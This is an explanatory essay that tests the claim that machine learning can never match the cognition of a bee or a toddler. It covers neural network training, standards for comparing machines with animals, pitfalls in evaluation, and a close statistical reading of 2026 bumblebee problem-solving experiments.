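# Could machine learning match the mind of a bee or a toddler, and what would a theory of thought require?

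## The argument and the background it needs

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers start with a program full of adjustable numbers, show it examples, and let a procedure change the numbers until the program does well on the examples. Most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI), including chatbots and image recognition, is built this way. The ambition to simulate intelligence goes back at least to 1955, when four researchers proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College and gave AI its name. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it", as the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport recounts in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022).

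Some critics doubt that machine learning will ever prove that conjecture right. One version of their argument is roughly that today's software cannot adapt or learn as a toddler does, or even as a bee does. No equations describe how toddlers and bees do it, the argument continues, so the gap may never close.

### Four claims in one

Put that quickly, it sounds like a single thought. It contains four claims:

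1. Present software lacks adaptive reasoning and knowledge acquisition of the kind a bee or a toddler has.
2. No equations describe such cognition.
3. Nobody can build what they cannot describe in equations.
4. So software of the present kind will never match it.

It would be unfair to attribute all four claims to any one writer. The closest developed version of the argument is in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, by the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith. They hold that engineers will never build a machine with general cognition even at the level of a crow, and they offer what they regard as a mathematical proof. Because a crow is a vertebrate, this wording leaves open whether a machine could match a bee. Other critics hold only part of the argument. *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026), by roboticists at Brown University, grants that ChatGPT can produce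 a sonnet on demand and then asks whether this makes it intelligent, a question related to claim 1 but not to claim 4.

Some of these claims could be true and others false. Even if present software lacks what a bee has, a laboratory could publish a complete set of equations for the bee's brain next year. Claim 2 would then be false, but today's programs would be no more adaptive. Even if the equations are missing, claim 3 could be false, because people sometimes build things they cannot describe. Ordinary phones sort photographs of dogs from photographs of cats, though no programmer wrote the formula that separates them. And even if building does require equations, claim 4 does not follow, since equations that nobody has today may be found later. To support "never", claim 2 would have to be that there will never be any equations, which is a much stronger claim than that there are none now.

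In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) makes this point against Landgrebe and Smith. He notes how often they write of "existing" mathematics or any "known" type of model, and replies that our inability to do something with present methods is a practical limitation, not a logical impossibility.

Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. For claim 1, the evidence comes from experiments that give bees, children and programs comparable tasks and compare the results. This claim also goes out of date fastest, because a finding about one year's software may not hold for the next year's.

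Establishing Claim 2 requires going through the candidate theories and showing where each one falls short. Landgrebe and Smith instead point out that the standard neuroscience textbook, *Principles of Neural Science*, contains almost no mathematics in its 1,696 pages. But a textbook contains what its editors think students need, and researchers can publish mathematical models elsewhere.

Claim 3 cannot hold for everything people build, though it may hold for minds. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for about a century before Sadi Carnot worked out a theory of heat engines in 1824. Landgrebe and Smith defend a narrower version of the claim, that emulating a system in software requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. This version depends on what "emulate" means. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which copies the way a system does something, from simulation,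 which only has to produce the same results. A program that found its way home as well as a bee does, but by its own method, would need no model of the bee's brain. The Dartmouth group conjectured that a precise description would be enough to build a mind, but it does not follow that such a description is required, as claim 3 says.

That leaves "never", which can refer to different kinds of impossibility. Landgrebe and Smith distinguish technical impossibility (today's technology cannot do it) from physical impossibility (it would break a law of physics) and mathematical impossibility (no solution to the problem exists). Technical impossibility doesn't support claim 4, since it only repeats claim 1. A proof would support it, or failing that, a very long record of failure. Rapaport holds in his 2022 text that only a logical or mathematical argument could show some part of cognition to be beyond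 computation. He adds that no such argument has won the kind of acceptance that mathematicians give the halting problem proof, which shows that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. His standard is slightly too demanding for claim 4, which concerns only software of the present kind. A proven limit on trained networks would be enough, even if it didn't apply to other kinds of program.

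### How a neural network learns

The "present kind" of software is mostly neural networks, which are programs with adjustable numbers called weights. An example with one weight is enough to show how training works.

Suppose a program has to guess the price of an order of cinema tickets from the number of tickets. Its guess is the weight, *w*, times that number, and *w* starts at 1. The first example is an order of 2 tickets that cost 6 pounds. The program guesses 1 × 2 = 2, which is 4 too low. A common way to score a guess is to square the error, which gives 16 here. Calculus then supplies the slope of that score, meaning how steeply it rises or falls as the weight changes:

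slope = 2 × (number of tickets) × (guess − right answer) = 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16

The minus sign means that a larger weight would reduce the error. So the procedure raises the weight by a small fraction of the slope, say a twentieth, which is 0.8. Now *w* is 1.8, the guess is 3.6, and the squared error has dropped from 16 to 5.76. A second pass over the same example takes the weight to 2.28 and a third to about 2.57. The weight approaches 3, the price of one ticket, although nobody gave the program that price.

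A real network does this with millions or billions of weights at once. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, makes a simple adjustment, such as turning negative totals into zero, and passes the result on. Without the adjustment, any stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. When the output is wrong, a method called backpropagation works backwards from the error to find the slope for every weight, and the procedure nudges all of them.

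A language model is a neural network that learns in this way to predict text. During training, it receives a stretch of writing, such as "the bee flew back to the", and gives a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. If the next word is "hive" and the model gave it a low probability, that counts as error, and the weights shift. Developers often train the model further to answer questions, read images and use tools.

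A network of this sort is itself a set of equations, which a computer evaluates every time the network runs. Landgrebe and Smith call it an "implicit" mathematical model. So claims 2 and 3 must mean equations in the explanatory sense, a description of cognition that a person could write down and understand before building anything, rather than equations of any kind. The ticket program ended up with the right price in its one weight, where anyone can read it, but nobody can read a theory of language off billions of weights in the same way.

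After training stops, the weights don't change in ordinary use, however many people use the system. A chatbot may still answer the same question differently on two occasions because its software usually chooses words partly at random.

A language model can use new information in its current input without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a user tells it that a "dorvel" is a cup with two handles, it can use the word correctly for the rest of the conversation. In a new conversation, it no longer has that definition unless the software around the model (its harness) saved a note and feeds it back in. In continual learning, a system keeps learning from new experience after its first training, retains what it learns, and does not lose what it already knew. A toddler who learns a word at breakfast may well still remember it at supper. Claim 1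 therefore depends in good part on whether in-context learning counts as knowledge acquisition.

### Cognition, and the brains that do it

Cognition here means what a mind does with information when it perceives, learns, remembers, reasons and solves problems. This report treats consciousness, in the sense of there being something it feels like to be a creature, as a separate matter. Some people, including Rapaport, count consciousness as an aspect of cognition. But experiments on bees and infants measure what they do, and we could tell whether a machine matches them without knowing whether the machine or the bee feels anything.

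The bee does its part of this work with a small brain of roughly one million neurons. *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives a worker honeybee about 810,000 neurons in roughly one cubic millimetre, with about 430,000 of them in the lobes that process vision. In a solitary desert species, Barrett and Godfrey (2026), in *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling*, counted an average of 1.44 million brain cells in females and 0.89 million in males, though their method counted all cells, not only neurons.

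The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, about a hundred thousand times as many as a honeybee's. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced this figure to the brains of just four men. From that sample, one can conclude only that the average lies between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five women using the same technique gave a figure of 67 billion, and nobody has a clear explanation for the difference.

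These neuron counts are not comparable to the number of weights in a network. A weight belongs to a connection between two units, so its nearest counterpart in a brain is the synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights, about twice as many as a human brain has neurons, but each neuron has a great many synapses. *On human nanoscale synaptome* estimates the number of synapses as half the number of neurons times the average number of synapses per neuron, halving because every synapse joins two cells. With an illustrative thousand synapses per neuron, 86 billion neurons would give 43 trillion synapses. Even a synapse is only a loose match for a weight, because it is living tissue that changes with use rather than one fixed number.

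Neuron counts don't rank minds among animals either. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human average. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, and the researchers suggest a link with specialised sensing and movement. Where neurons are and how they connect evidently matters a good deal.

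### Why bees and toddlers

In 1950, a skeptic might have challenged a computer to a game of chess to show its limits. The comparison with a toddler or an insect reflects a later disappointment, most famously described by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that engineers found it very hard or impossible to build a machine that saw and moved about as well as a one-year-old.

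In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec recalls that in the early 1970s, research groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to computers whose reasoning programs worked about as well as college freshmen. The best of the resulting robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and they often failed altogether, doing much worse than a six-month-old child. About two decades later, Carnegie Mellon University had computers that could play chess among the top hundred players in the world if someone typed in the moves, but a machine to find and move the pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

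His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become so good at both that we do not notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old. People do it badly, but this was hard to see before there were computers to compare them with.

This is why bees and toddlers are a difficult test for machines. Neither can do algebra, but both can get around a cluttered world and learn from it. Bumblebees can even learn to solve simple puzzles. Bees are also useful to a critic because Moravec judged that the computers in the best robots of his day were already just powerful enough to simulate an insect's nervous system. If he was right, a shortage of computing power stopped being a good excuse decades ago, at least for insects. His estimate is rough, however,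 because he calculated the computing power needed to match the human retina and extrapolated from that to other nervous systems.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the observation does not hold as a general rule. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright a picture is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers find neither kind interesting, so they work on tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. If we look only at those tasks, what is hard for people will always seem easy for machines, and vice versa.

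This is a good objection to using the paradox as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to the particular cases, which are all that claim 1 needs, because the robots of the 1970s did fumble their blocks. Some of those cases persist today. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* contrasts AI that can get through the scientific literature in an afternoon with robots that struggle with a pipette.

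Moravec doesn't support Claim 4. He expected robots to learn like small mammals between 2010 and 2020 and to reason between 2030 and 2040, so he saw the gap as temporary. Part of the gap has since closed. Narayanan points out that computer vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013. The main ideas behind that advance dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out, and largely needed faster chips. Anyone who concluded in 2010 that the long record of failure in vision showed a permanent limit would have been wrong within about three years.

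## Deciding what would count as a match

The robots of the early 1970s were plainly worse than a baby at handling blocks, so nobody needed a careful definition of a match. Better machines are harder to judge because they can get the right answer for a bad reason. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. It was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because rulers had often appeared beside malignant lesions, but not benign ones, in its training examples.

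Whether such a network matches a dermatologist depends on what "match" means. It can mean at least four things, from the weakest standard to the strongest:

1. The result standard: the machine does as well as the animal or person on a particular task.
2. The variation standard: it still does as well when someone changes the task in ways that should not matter.
3. The experience standard: it gains the same skill from comparable experience.
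4. The mechanism standard: it does the task by the same internal process.

### What each standard asks for

People who just want a job done will usually accept the result standard. A fruit grower who buys pollinating robots cares whether the trees bear fruit. Even some critics of AI accept this standard for certain tasks. The writer Eryk Salvaggio, who denies that language models think, grants in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) that code either runs or doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. He adds that many other uses of language have no such test.

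A language model can meet the result standard and fail the variation standard. In one common analogy puzzle, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the solver has to change *pqrs* in the same way. In 2023, researchers reported that GPT-3 beat or nearly equalled people on four sets of analogy problems, including puzzles like this one. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then gave GPT-3 and later GPT models the same kind of puzzle with a made-up alphabet, in which some letters had swapped places or symbols such as % replaced letters. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse, as Mitchell reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

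The variation standard matters to anyone who relies on a system outside the conditions of the test. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) applied a strict form of it to newer models. They built 1,600 puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles used simple concepts such as inside and outside, with ten test grids for each rule. The best model got 63.5% of the test grids right on average, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

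If a model either applied the right rule without error or lacked it, it would solve all ten grids or none, and those two percentages would be equal. The difference suggests that the models often had a rule that worked only some of the time, or applied the right rule unreliably. A grid with one wrong cell counts as unsolved, so occasional errors could explain part of the difference. The researchers tested only models whose weights anyone can download, so the result may not hold for the strongest commercial systems.

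Language models meet the variation standard for grammar but fail the experience standard. Mitchell, who doubts much else about them, accepts that they have grasped syntax. A chatbot that has just learned what a dorvel is can correctly write "three chipped dorvels", so it can apply its grammar to unfamiliar words. But it learned that grammar from far more language than a child could ever hear.

The experience standard appeals to people who think that intelligence lies in learning, and it fits claim 1, which is partly about acquiring knowledge. But it is hard to apply, because someone has to decide what counts as experience. A bee on its first flight already has a brain that evolution has shaped over millions of years. If training a network is more like childhood than like evolution, all the training text counts as experience; otherwise, the comparison should start after training.

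A machine could meet this standard and still fail the mechanism standard. Suppose a bee needs ten visits to learn that blue flowers hold sugar and yellow ones do not. An engineer could build a robot that learned the same thing in ten visits by keeping a running score for each colour in a spreadsheet. The robot would learn about flowers as quickly as the bee, but nobody would expect the bee's brain to work like a spreadsheet.

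A neuroscientist who wants to understand bees would therefore require the mechanism standard, which corresponds to emulation in Rapaport's sense. A system can meet this standard to different degrees. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes the Minimal Cognitive Grid, a scheme for assessing how far a system copies only the function of a mind's parts and how far it copies their structure. For example, a model of bee navigation might copy the wiring of a brain region but ignore the chemistry. Anyone who requires "the same mechanism" therefore has to specify the level at which it should be the same.

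### Judging by behaviour or by mechanism

In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in a commentary in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. They define general intelligence as covering a wide enough range of domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with strong performance in each.

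Their best argument is that it would be a double standard to ask more of a machine than we ask of other people. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their point that we judge other people's intelligence by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, and "do not attempt to peer inside their heads". Johnson, writing for the university, lists their three tiers of evidence. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, the next is expert work such as gold-medal results at olympiads, and the highest is revolutionary discovery, which few people achieve. The four hold that the best models have reached the first two.

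They also reply to the complaint that models need too much data by pointing out that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. This is correct about chess and a good defence of the result standard, but it doesn't help much with claim 1, because a critic who says that machines lack a toddler's way of acquiring knowledge is talking about how they learn. Even if two masters play equally well, we would expect the quicker learner to get good at a new game first.

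Salvaggio objects that the argument is circular. Fluent, thoughtful language used to be a sign of thought because only thinking creatures produced it. Engineers then built systems to produce it, so when those systems do, it shows that the engineers succeeded, but not that the systems think. This is a strong objection to tests that a machine can pass by sounding right, such as the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a person from a machine by text conversation. Johnson notes that judges in one such test took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. The objection is weaker against tests with a checkable outcome, as Salvaggio's own remark about code suggests.

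The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a more general objection in a comment on the Daily Nous post. He imagines a table that lists a sensible reply to every typed conversation anyone could have. A machine that looked up its replies in this table would behave perfectly well but have no intelligence. The table would not fit in the universe, but Maudlin thinks this doesn't matter, because the example only has to show that good behaviour does not guarantee intelligence. When we infer that other people are intelligent, we rely not only on their behaviour but also on our knowledge that they are built much as we are.

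Maudlin is right that behaviour can't define intelligence, but it can still be good evidence of it. Because the lookup table could not exist, a real machine that copes with endless new questions must be doing something other than looking up whole replies, though what that is remains an open question.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) accuses the four of treating people and language models as two black boxes, when only the human mind is one. He argues that we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation for what they do, but we do have one for language models, which is that engineers optimised them to predict text. In his view, establishing general intelligence in a machine would require behaviour that its known mechanism could not fully explain.

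This is the best short statement of the case for requiring a mechanism, but it relies too heavily on the training procedure as an explanation. Training explains how the weights got their values but not what the network does with them, just as natural selection explains why bees have brains but not how a bee finds its way home. Bergen concedes that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities arose. Vannacci's test is also odd because a machine that engineers understood completely could never pass it, whatever it could do.

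For Mitchell, neither high scores nor knowledge of the training method is enough. In an interview introduced in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and should adapt those psychologists use on babies and animals. She told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that she does not think language models yet have the kind of world model people use to deal with novelty. A world model is a part of a system that predicts how its surroundings will change. She is agnostic about whether intelligence needs a body, though she thinks having one makes learning more efficient.

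She is interested in mechanism largely because knowing how a system gets its answers gives us a better chance of predicting where it will fail. Her group tested this idea on ConceptARC, an earlier set of 480 grid puzzles, by asking for the rule as well as the answer. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 got about 76% of the grids right when it could run code, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, versus about 7% of people's.

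In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the arbitrary number that stood for each colour, and deleting the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave a wrong answer on the test grid. The comparison with people is imperfect because the people saw coloured pictures while the models received numbers, and because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the human rules. All three models they studied date from 2025 or earlier.

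Claim 1 doesn't require the mechanism standard, since a robot that adapted and learned as well as a bee would refute the claim even if it worked quite differently inside. The result standard is too weak, since a program can score well on one fixed task without adapting to anything. The most direct evidence on claim 1 concerns variation and experience. Evidence about mechanism helps by showing which variations to try.

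### How comparisons go wrong

In 1904, many experts in Germany believed that a horse named Clever Hans could do arithmetic. He answered questions by tapping a hoof, even when his trainer was away, which seemed to rule out a trick. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. The horse was stopping in response to small changes in the questioner's expression. Mitchell recounts the case as a warning to AI researchers, who she thinks rarely run controls of this kind.

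The usual safeguard is Morgan's canon, which the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan set out in 1894. Under this rule, researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one is enough. Reading faces is enough to explain Hans's tapping, so researchers following the canon would prefer that explanation to arithmetic. But the canon is only a rule for choosing between explanations that both fit the facts. Pfungst settled the matter by finding conditions in which the two explanations predicted different things.

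Children can get too much credit as well. In 2007, researchers showed infants a wooden shape struggling to climb a hill. In some scenes one puppet pushed it up, and in others a different puppet pushed it down. The infants nearly always reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they had it bounce in the hindering scenes instead, infants preferred the hinderer. The first team disputed this, but in 2024 a repeat of the study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. A machine that failed this test might therefore be doing no worse than infants do.

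With language models, the lower explanation is often memory. If the training data contained the test questions or close copies, a problem researchers call contamination, a high score may show recall and not reasoning. Mitchell's example is GPT-4, which did very well on programming questions published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Exams written for people are especially misleading because they are designed for candidates who have not memorised large parts of the internet. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue for abandoning human tests for AI altogether.

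Comparisons can also be unfair to machines. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the knowledge inside a system that underlies an ability, from performance, what the system does on a given occasion. A person with laryngitis, for example, may be unable to sing a song but still know the words. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies this distinction to machines and asks when a strange failure reveals a deep difference from humans and when the failure is only superficial.

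For example, when Beger and colleagues gave o3 the grid puzzles as pictures instead of numbers, it produced the right grid on only 29% of them but stated the intended rule on 40%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so some of the failures came from misreading the picture. The made-up alphabets may raise a similar problem. Finding the next letter in an unfamiliar order takes some counting, so a model that is good at analogies could still fail because it counts badly.

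Poor vision excuses a machine's failure if the claim is about abstract reasoning, but not if the claim is that machines cannot get around the world as a bee does. It is also no excuse on tests of vision itself, such as BabyVision, a benchmark of the visual skills of young children.

It is also unfair to score machines, or any nonhumans, against an inflated idea of human competence. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. In 2024, a competition offered $600,000 for a program that solved more than 85% of a private set of ARC puzzles. People averaged 64% on a public set that was somewhat easier. The 85% threshold is fine as a target for a prize, but the average person would fail if it were treated as the human level.

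### A checklist for headlines

When a headline announces that a machine has matched, beaten or fallen short of a bee, a child or an adult, these questions are worth asking:

- Which of the four standards did the researchers test, and does the headline claim a stronger one?
- Did they measure real people or animals on the same task? Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue that the human side needs as much rigour as the machine side.
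- Could the questions, or others very like them, have been in the training data?
- Does the score survive small changes? For some language models, reordering the answers to multiple-choice questions is enough to alter it, according to Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*.
- Is there a duller explanation for a success, and did anyone design a control that could have confirmed it?
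- Could a failure come from the way the machine received the task or had to answer? On ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the ARC family, a model's score can depend heavily on its harness.
- How much experience did each side have beforehand, and what did its designers or evolution build in?
- Which model did they test, and how old is it?

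## Establishing what bees can do

In June 2026, several news outlets reported that bumblebees could solve problems much as chimpanzees do. If they can, a machine has to do something fairly remarkable to match a bee. Matching one would be much easier if the bees succeeded through luck or habit.

The reports were about a paper in *Science* by Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and four colleagues. According to the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, their experiment is an insect version of one that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler carried out with chimpanzees more than a century ago. Köhler hung a banana out of reach, and the chimpanzees stacked boxes to get to it. The bees had a ball instead of boxes and an artificial flower instead of a banana.

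### The ball and the ceiling

The bees were tested in a round chamber about 10 centimetres across and 3.2 centimetres high (Prisco, 2026, *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment*). They could not fly inside it or reach the ceiling from the floor. All were female workers just a few weeks old, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly*.

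Before the test, each bee in the main group found sugar solution in a blue ring, the "flower", on the floor. It also came across a small foam ball, which turned out to be harmless. Then it found the ball on top of the flower and had to push it off to drink.

In the test, the researchers moved the flower to the ceiling, above one of four ball-sized pits in the floor. A bee could reach the flower by rolling the ball into that pit and climbing onto the ball. Each bee had a single trial of at most 15 minutes, and about 75% succeeded. No bees solved the same problem in two control groups, one that knew the flower but had never encountered the ball and one that knew neither.

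A very few bees ignored the ball and hung from the ceiling to try to drink. Bhambore told Kovac (2026, *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*) that the team could not count this as a success and left it out of the paper. The success rate therefore slightly understates how many bees found some way to the flower.

### What the training had already taught them

In the university's announcement, Bhambore says that the bees "had never been trained to roll the ball". This seems to conflict with his team's data archive, *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), which lists a training step in which bees displaced the ball to get at the reward. The announcement's claim that nobody trained the bees to move the ball underneath the flower is better supported.

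Raihani, who has written a forthcoming book on animal intelligence, is impressed by the experiments. But she notes in *Can bees stop doing stuff, please?* that bees succeeded only if they had already earned food by moving the ball. To her, this suggests that they relied on a learned association between moving the ball and getting food, and could not reason their way to the solution without it.

Loukola explains the control groups' failure differently. He told Prisco that bees fear new objects, so they first need to learn that the ball is safe. The control groups' results don't show whether he or Raihani is right, because bees that had never encountered the ball had learned neither that it was safe nor to associate it with food. Testing bees that had got used to the ball without ever earning food by moving it would have distinguished between the two explanations.

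Raihani's association cannot be the whole explanation. The bees pushed the ball away from the flower in training but had to bring it to the flower in the test. A bee that had learned only that moving the ball brings food would have a reason to push it around the chamber, but not to choose one pit over another.

### Whether play and luck could do it

The bees may have succeeded with the pit by chance. Bumblebees roll balls even when they gain nothing from it, a habit that the doctoral thesis *Do bumblebees play?* examines in detail. The bees in the test may have just been playing, and climbed up to the flower when the ball happened to end up below it. Loukola acknowledges in NPR's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* that his first experiment allows this explanation.

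A rough calculation shows how well luck could do. Suppose that a playful bee rolls the ball from pit to pit without any aim, and that each time the ball drops into a pit, it is the right one with probability 1/4. The chance that it has reached the right pit at least once after *n* drops is:

1 − (3/4)ⁿ

For five drops, this comes to 76%, almost exactly the success rate the team reported. Real bees may have rolled the ball less often or less evenly than this, but each bee had 15 minutes, and the first experiment's success rate doesn't rule out luck. The control groups don't rule it out either, because a bee wary of a strange ball won't play with it.

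Bhambore points out that the successful bees moved in a more directed way. That is some evidence of a goal, but luck would produce part of the same pattern. An aimless bee whose ball happens to roll straight into the right pit will count as a success with a direct path, while one whose ball rolls around for 15 minutes without going in will count as a failure with a messy path.

The later experiments are much better evidence. In one, a barrier hid the flower from the ball's starting point. A bee had to find the flower, go back for the ball, get it through a small opening in the barrier, put it in the pit under the flower and climb up. Of the 22 bees the team analysed, 16 (73%) succeeded. NPR reports about 80% for bees that could not see the flower. These bees could not simply have steered the ball towards something blue they could see. Lars Chittka, a bee researcher at Queen Mary University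 of London who did not take part in the study, compared this to noticing a dead light bulb, fetching a ladder from another room and bringing it back to the right spot.

Luck is also less plausible here, because the ball had to pass through a small gap. But there is no obvious figure for how often an aimless bee would succeed, so the 73% has no baseline. A harder version with three barriers partly supplied one, because some bees had a flower to reach and a control group had none. If bees move balls only for fun, the ball should reach the last compartment equally often in both groups, but if they have a goal, it should get there more often when there is a flower. Loukola says that he and his colleagues designed their experiments to exclude play, among other explanations.

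### Twenty-three bees out of thirty

The last experiment is the easiest to check because each bee chose between two compartments. The flower was above one of them, and each bee had a chance to see which. Then the researchers put the ball in the middle, where the bee could see neither the flower nor the inside of the compartments. Refractor's *Bumblebees can solve problems like big-brained vertebrates* reports that 23 of the 30 bees rolled the ball into the correct compartment.

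If the bees were guessing, each would be right half the time, and we can work out how often at least 23 out of 30 would be right. Thirty bees can make their choices in 2³⁰ ways, or 1,073,741,824, all equally likely. The number of ways to get exactly 23 right is the number of ways to pick 23 bees out of 30:

- exactly 23 right: 2,035,800 ways
- exactly 24 right: 593,775 ways
- exactly 25 right: 142,506 ways
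- 26 or more right: 31,931 ways

These add up to 2,804,012, and dividing by the total gives a probability of about 0.0026, or 1 in 383. If 23 wrong choices would have seemed just as remarkable, the figure doubles to 0.0052, which is still small. The calculation treats the bees as independent, but bees from one colony might share a tendency, so the team's own analysis took colonies into account.

So 23 out of 30 is very unlikely to be luck, provided that each bee's result is its first choice. Refractor states that a trial ended as soon as the ball went into either compartment, but also that 16 of the 23 successful bees went directly to the correct one, "without first trying the wrong side". If the first entry ended the trial, no successful bee can have put the ball in the wrong compartment first, so it is unclear what the other seven did.

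Seven of the 23 successful bees may have started towards the wrong side and turned round before the ball went in, or taken a winding route to the correct one. In that case, all 23 made the right choice and the probability of 0.0026 stands. But if those seven put the ball in the wrong compartment and took it out again before succeeding, the bees made at most 16 correct first attempts, assuming that the seven that failed also went wrong at the start. Guessing would give 16 or more out of 30 about 43% of the time. The result would then show that most bees eventually put the ball in the correct compartment, which a bee could also do by trying one side and then the other.

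The data archive does not record which side each bee tried first. It does record whether the ball took a direct path and whether the bee made corrections or major corrections on the way, but "not direct" covers both a winding route and a wrong turn. Success is defined simply as moving the ball into the correct compartment, so both readings remain possible. However, the archive contains frame-by-frame positions of the bee and the ball for each trial, from which anyone could count the first entries. The probability of getting 20 or more correct first entries by guessing would be just under 5%, the usual cut-off for statistical significance. To reach 20, at least four of the seven indirect bees would need to have kept the ball out of the wrong compartment.

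The first reading seems more likely because it fits the stated rule for ending a trial and the researchers' description of the test as a choice. But an exact count would be better than this inference, since the case against luck depends heavily on this experiment.

### Having a goal and knowing how balls work

If the count holds up, the bees remembered where the flower was and took the ball there without seeing the flower, which is what the researchers mean by goal-directed behaviour. James Nieh, a biologist at the University of California San Diego, similarly told Prisco that bees can remember a hidden goal and move an object in relation to it.

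Loukola goes further and says that the bees needed to "kind of understand the physics of the task". The experiments support this less well. A bee that has learned to push balls for food might take one along on its way to where it last found food, without any idea that the ball will make a good step. Combining two habits in a new place would still be flexible, but it doesn't require understanding height or support. One way to find out would be to offer bees a choice between a ball and an object that is useless as a step. Smithsonian magazine reports that Bhambore told *Scientific American* the team wants to test whether bees can tell such objects apart.

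Bumblebees can learn to pull a string to bring a flower within reach, but this doesn't show that they understand the string is attached to the flower. *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks indicate means-end comprehension?* tested bees' choices between connected strings and strings with a gap. Bees with no experience of string pulling could not tell them apart. Experienced bees preferred the connected string, even in a new colour, but they did so by image matching, which means choosing whatever looked most like the arrangement that had previously led to a reward. Morgan's canon favours this explanation over means-end comprehension. Some much larger animals do no better. New Caledonian crows showed no significant preference for the connected string when researchers restricted their view of the results of pulling.

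### Sameness and difference

Older research tested whether bees can learn a rule that holds for things they have never seen. Wong's *Brainy Bees Think Abstractly* describes a 2001 experiment in which Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees in a Y-shaped maze. A bee saw a colour at the entrance, say blue, and then chose between a blue arm and a yellow one. It found sugar only in the arm that matched the entrance.

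A bee could pass this stage by learning that blue brings a reward. Giurfa and colleagues therefore replaced the colours with black-and-white patterns of vertical or horizontal bars. The bees chose the pattern that matched the one at the entrance, though they could not have learned in advance that vertical bars bring a reward. Bees that had learned the rule with smells also applied it to things they saw, so it wasn't tied to one sense. The researchers concluded that honeybees can form concepts of sameness and difference.

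The transfer to new patterns rules out simple associations with particular colours, but not a rule such as "go to whatever seems familiar". A bee that has just passed vertical bars may respond differently when it sees them again a moment later, and it could learn to follow that difference without comparing two things in any richer sense. This explanation is more demanding, though still possible, because the same kind of signal would also have to work for smells. The mechanism matters less for a comparison with machines, because bees' success with new patterns meets the variation standard however they achieve it.

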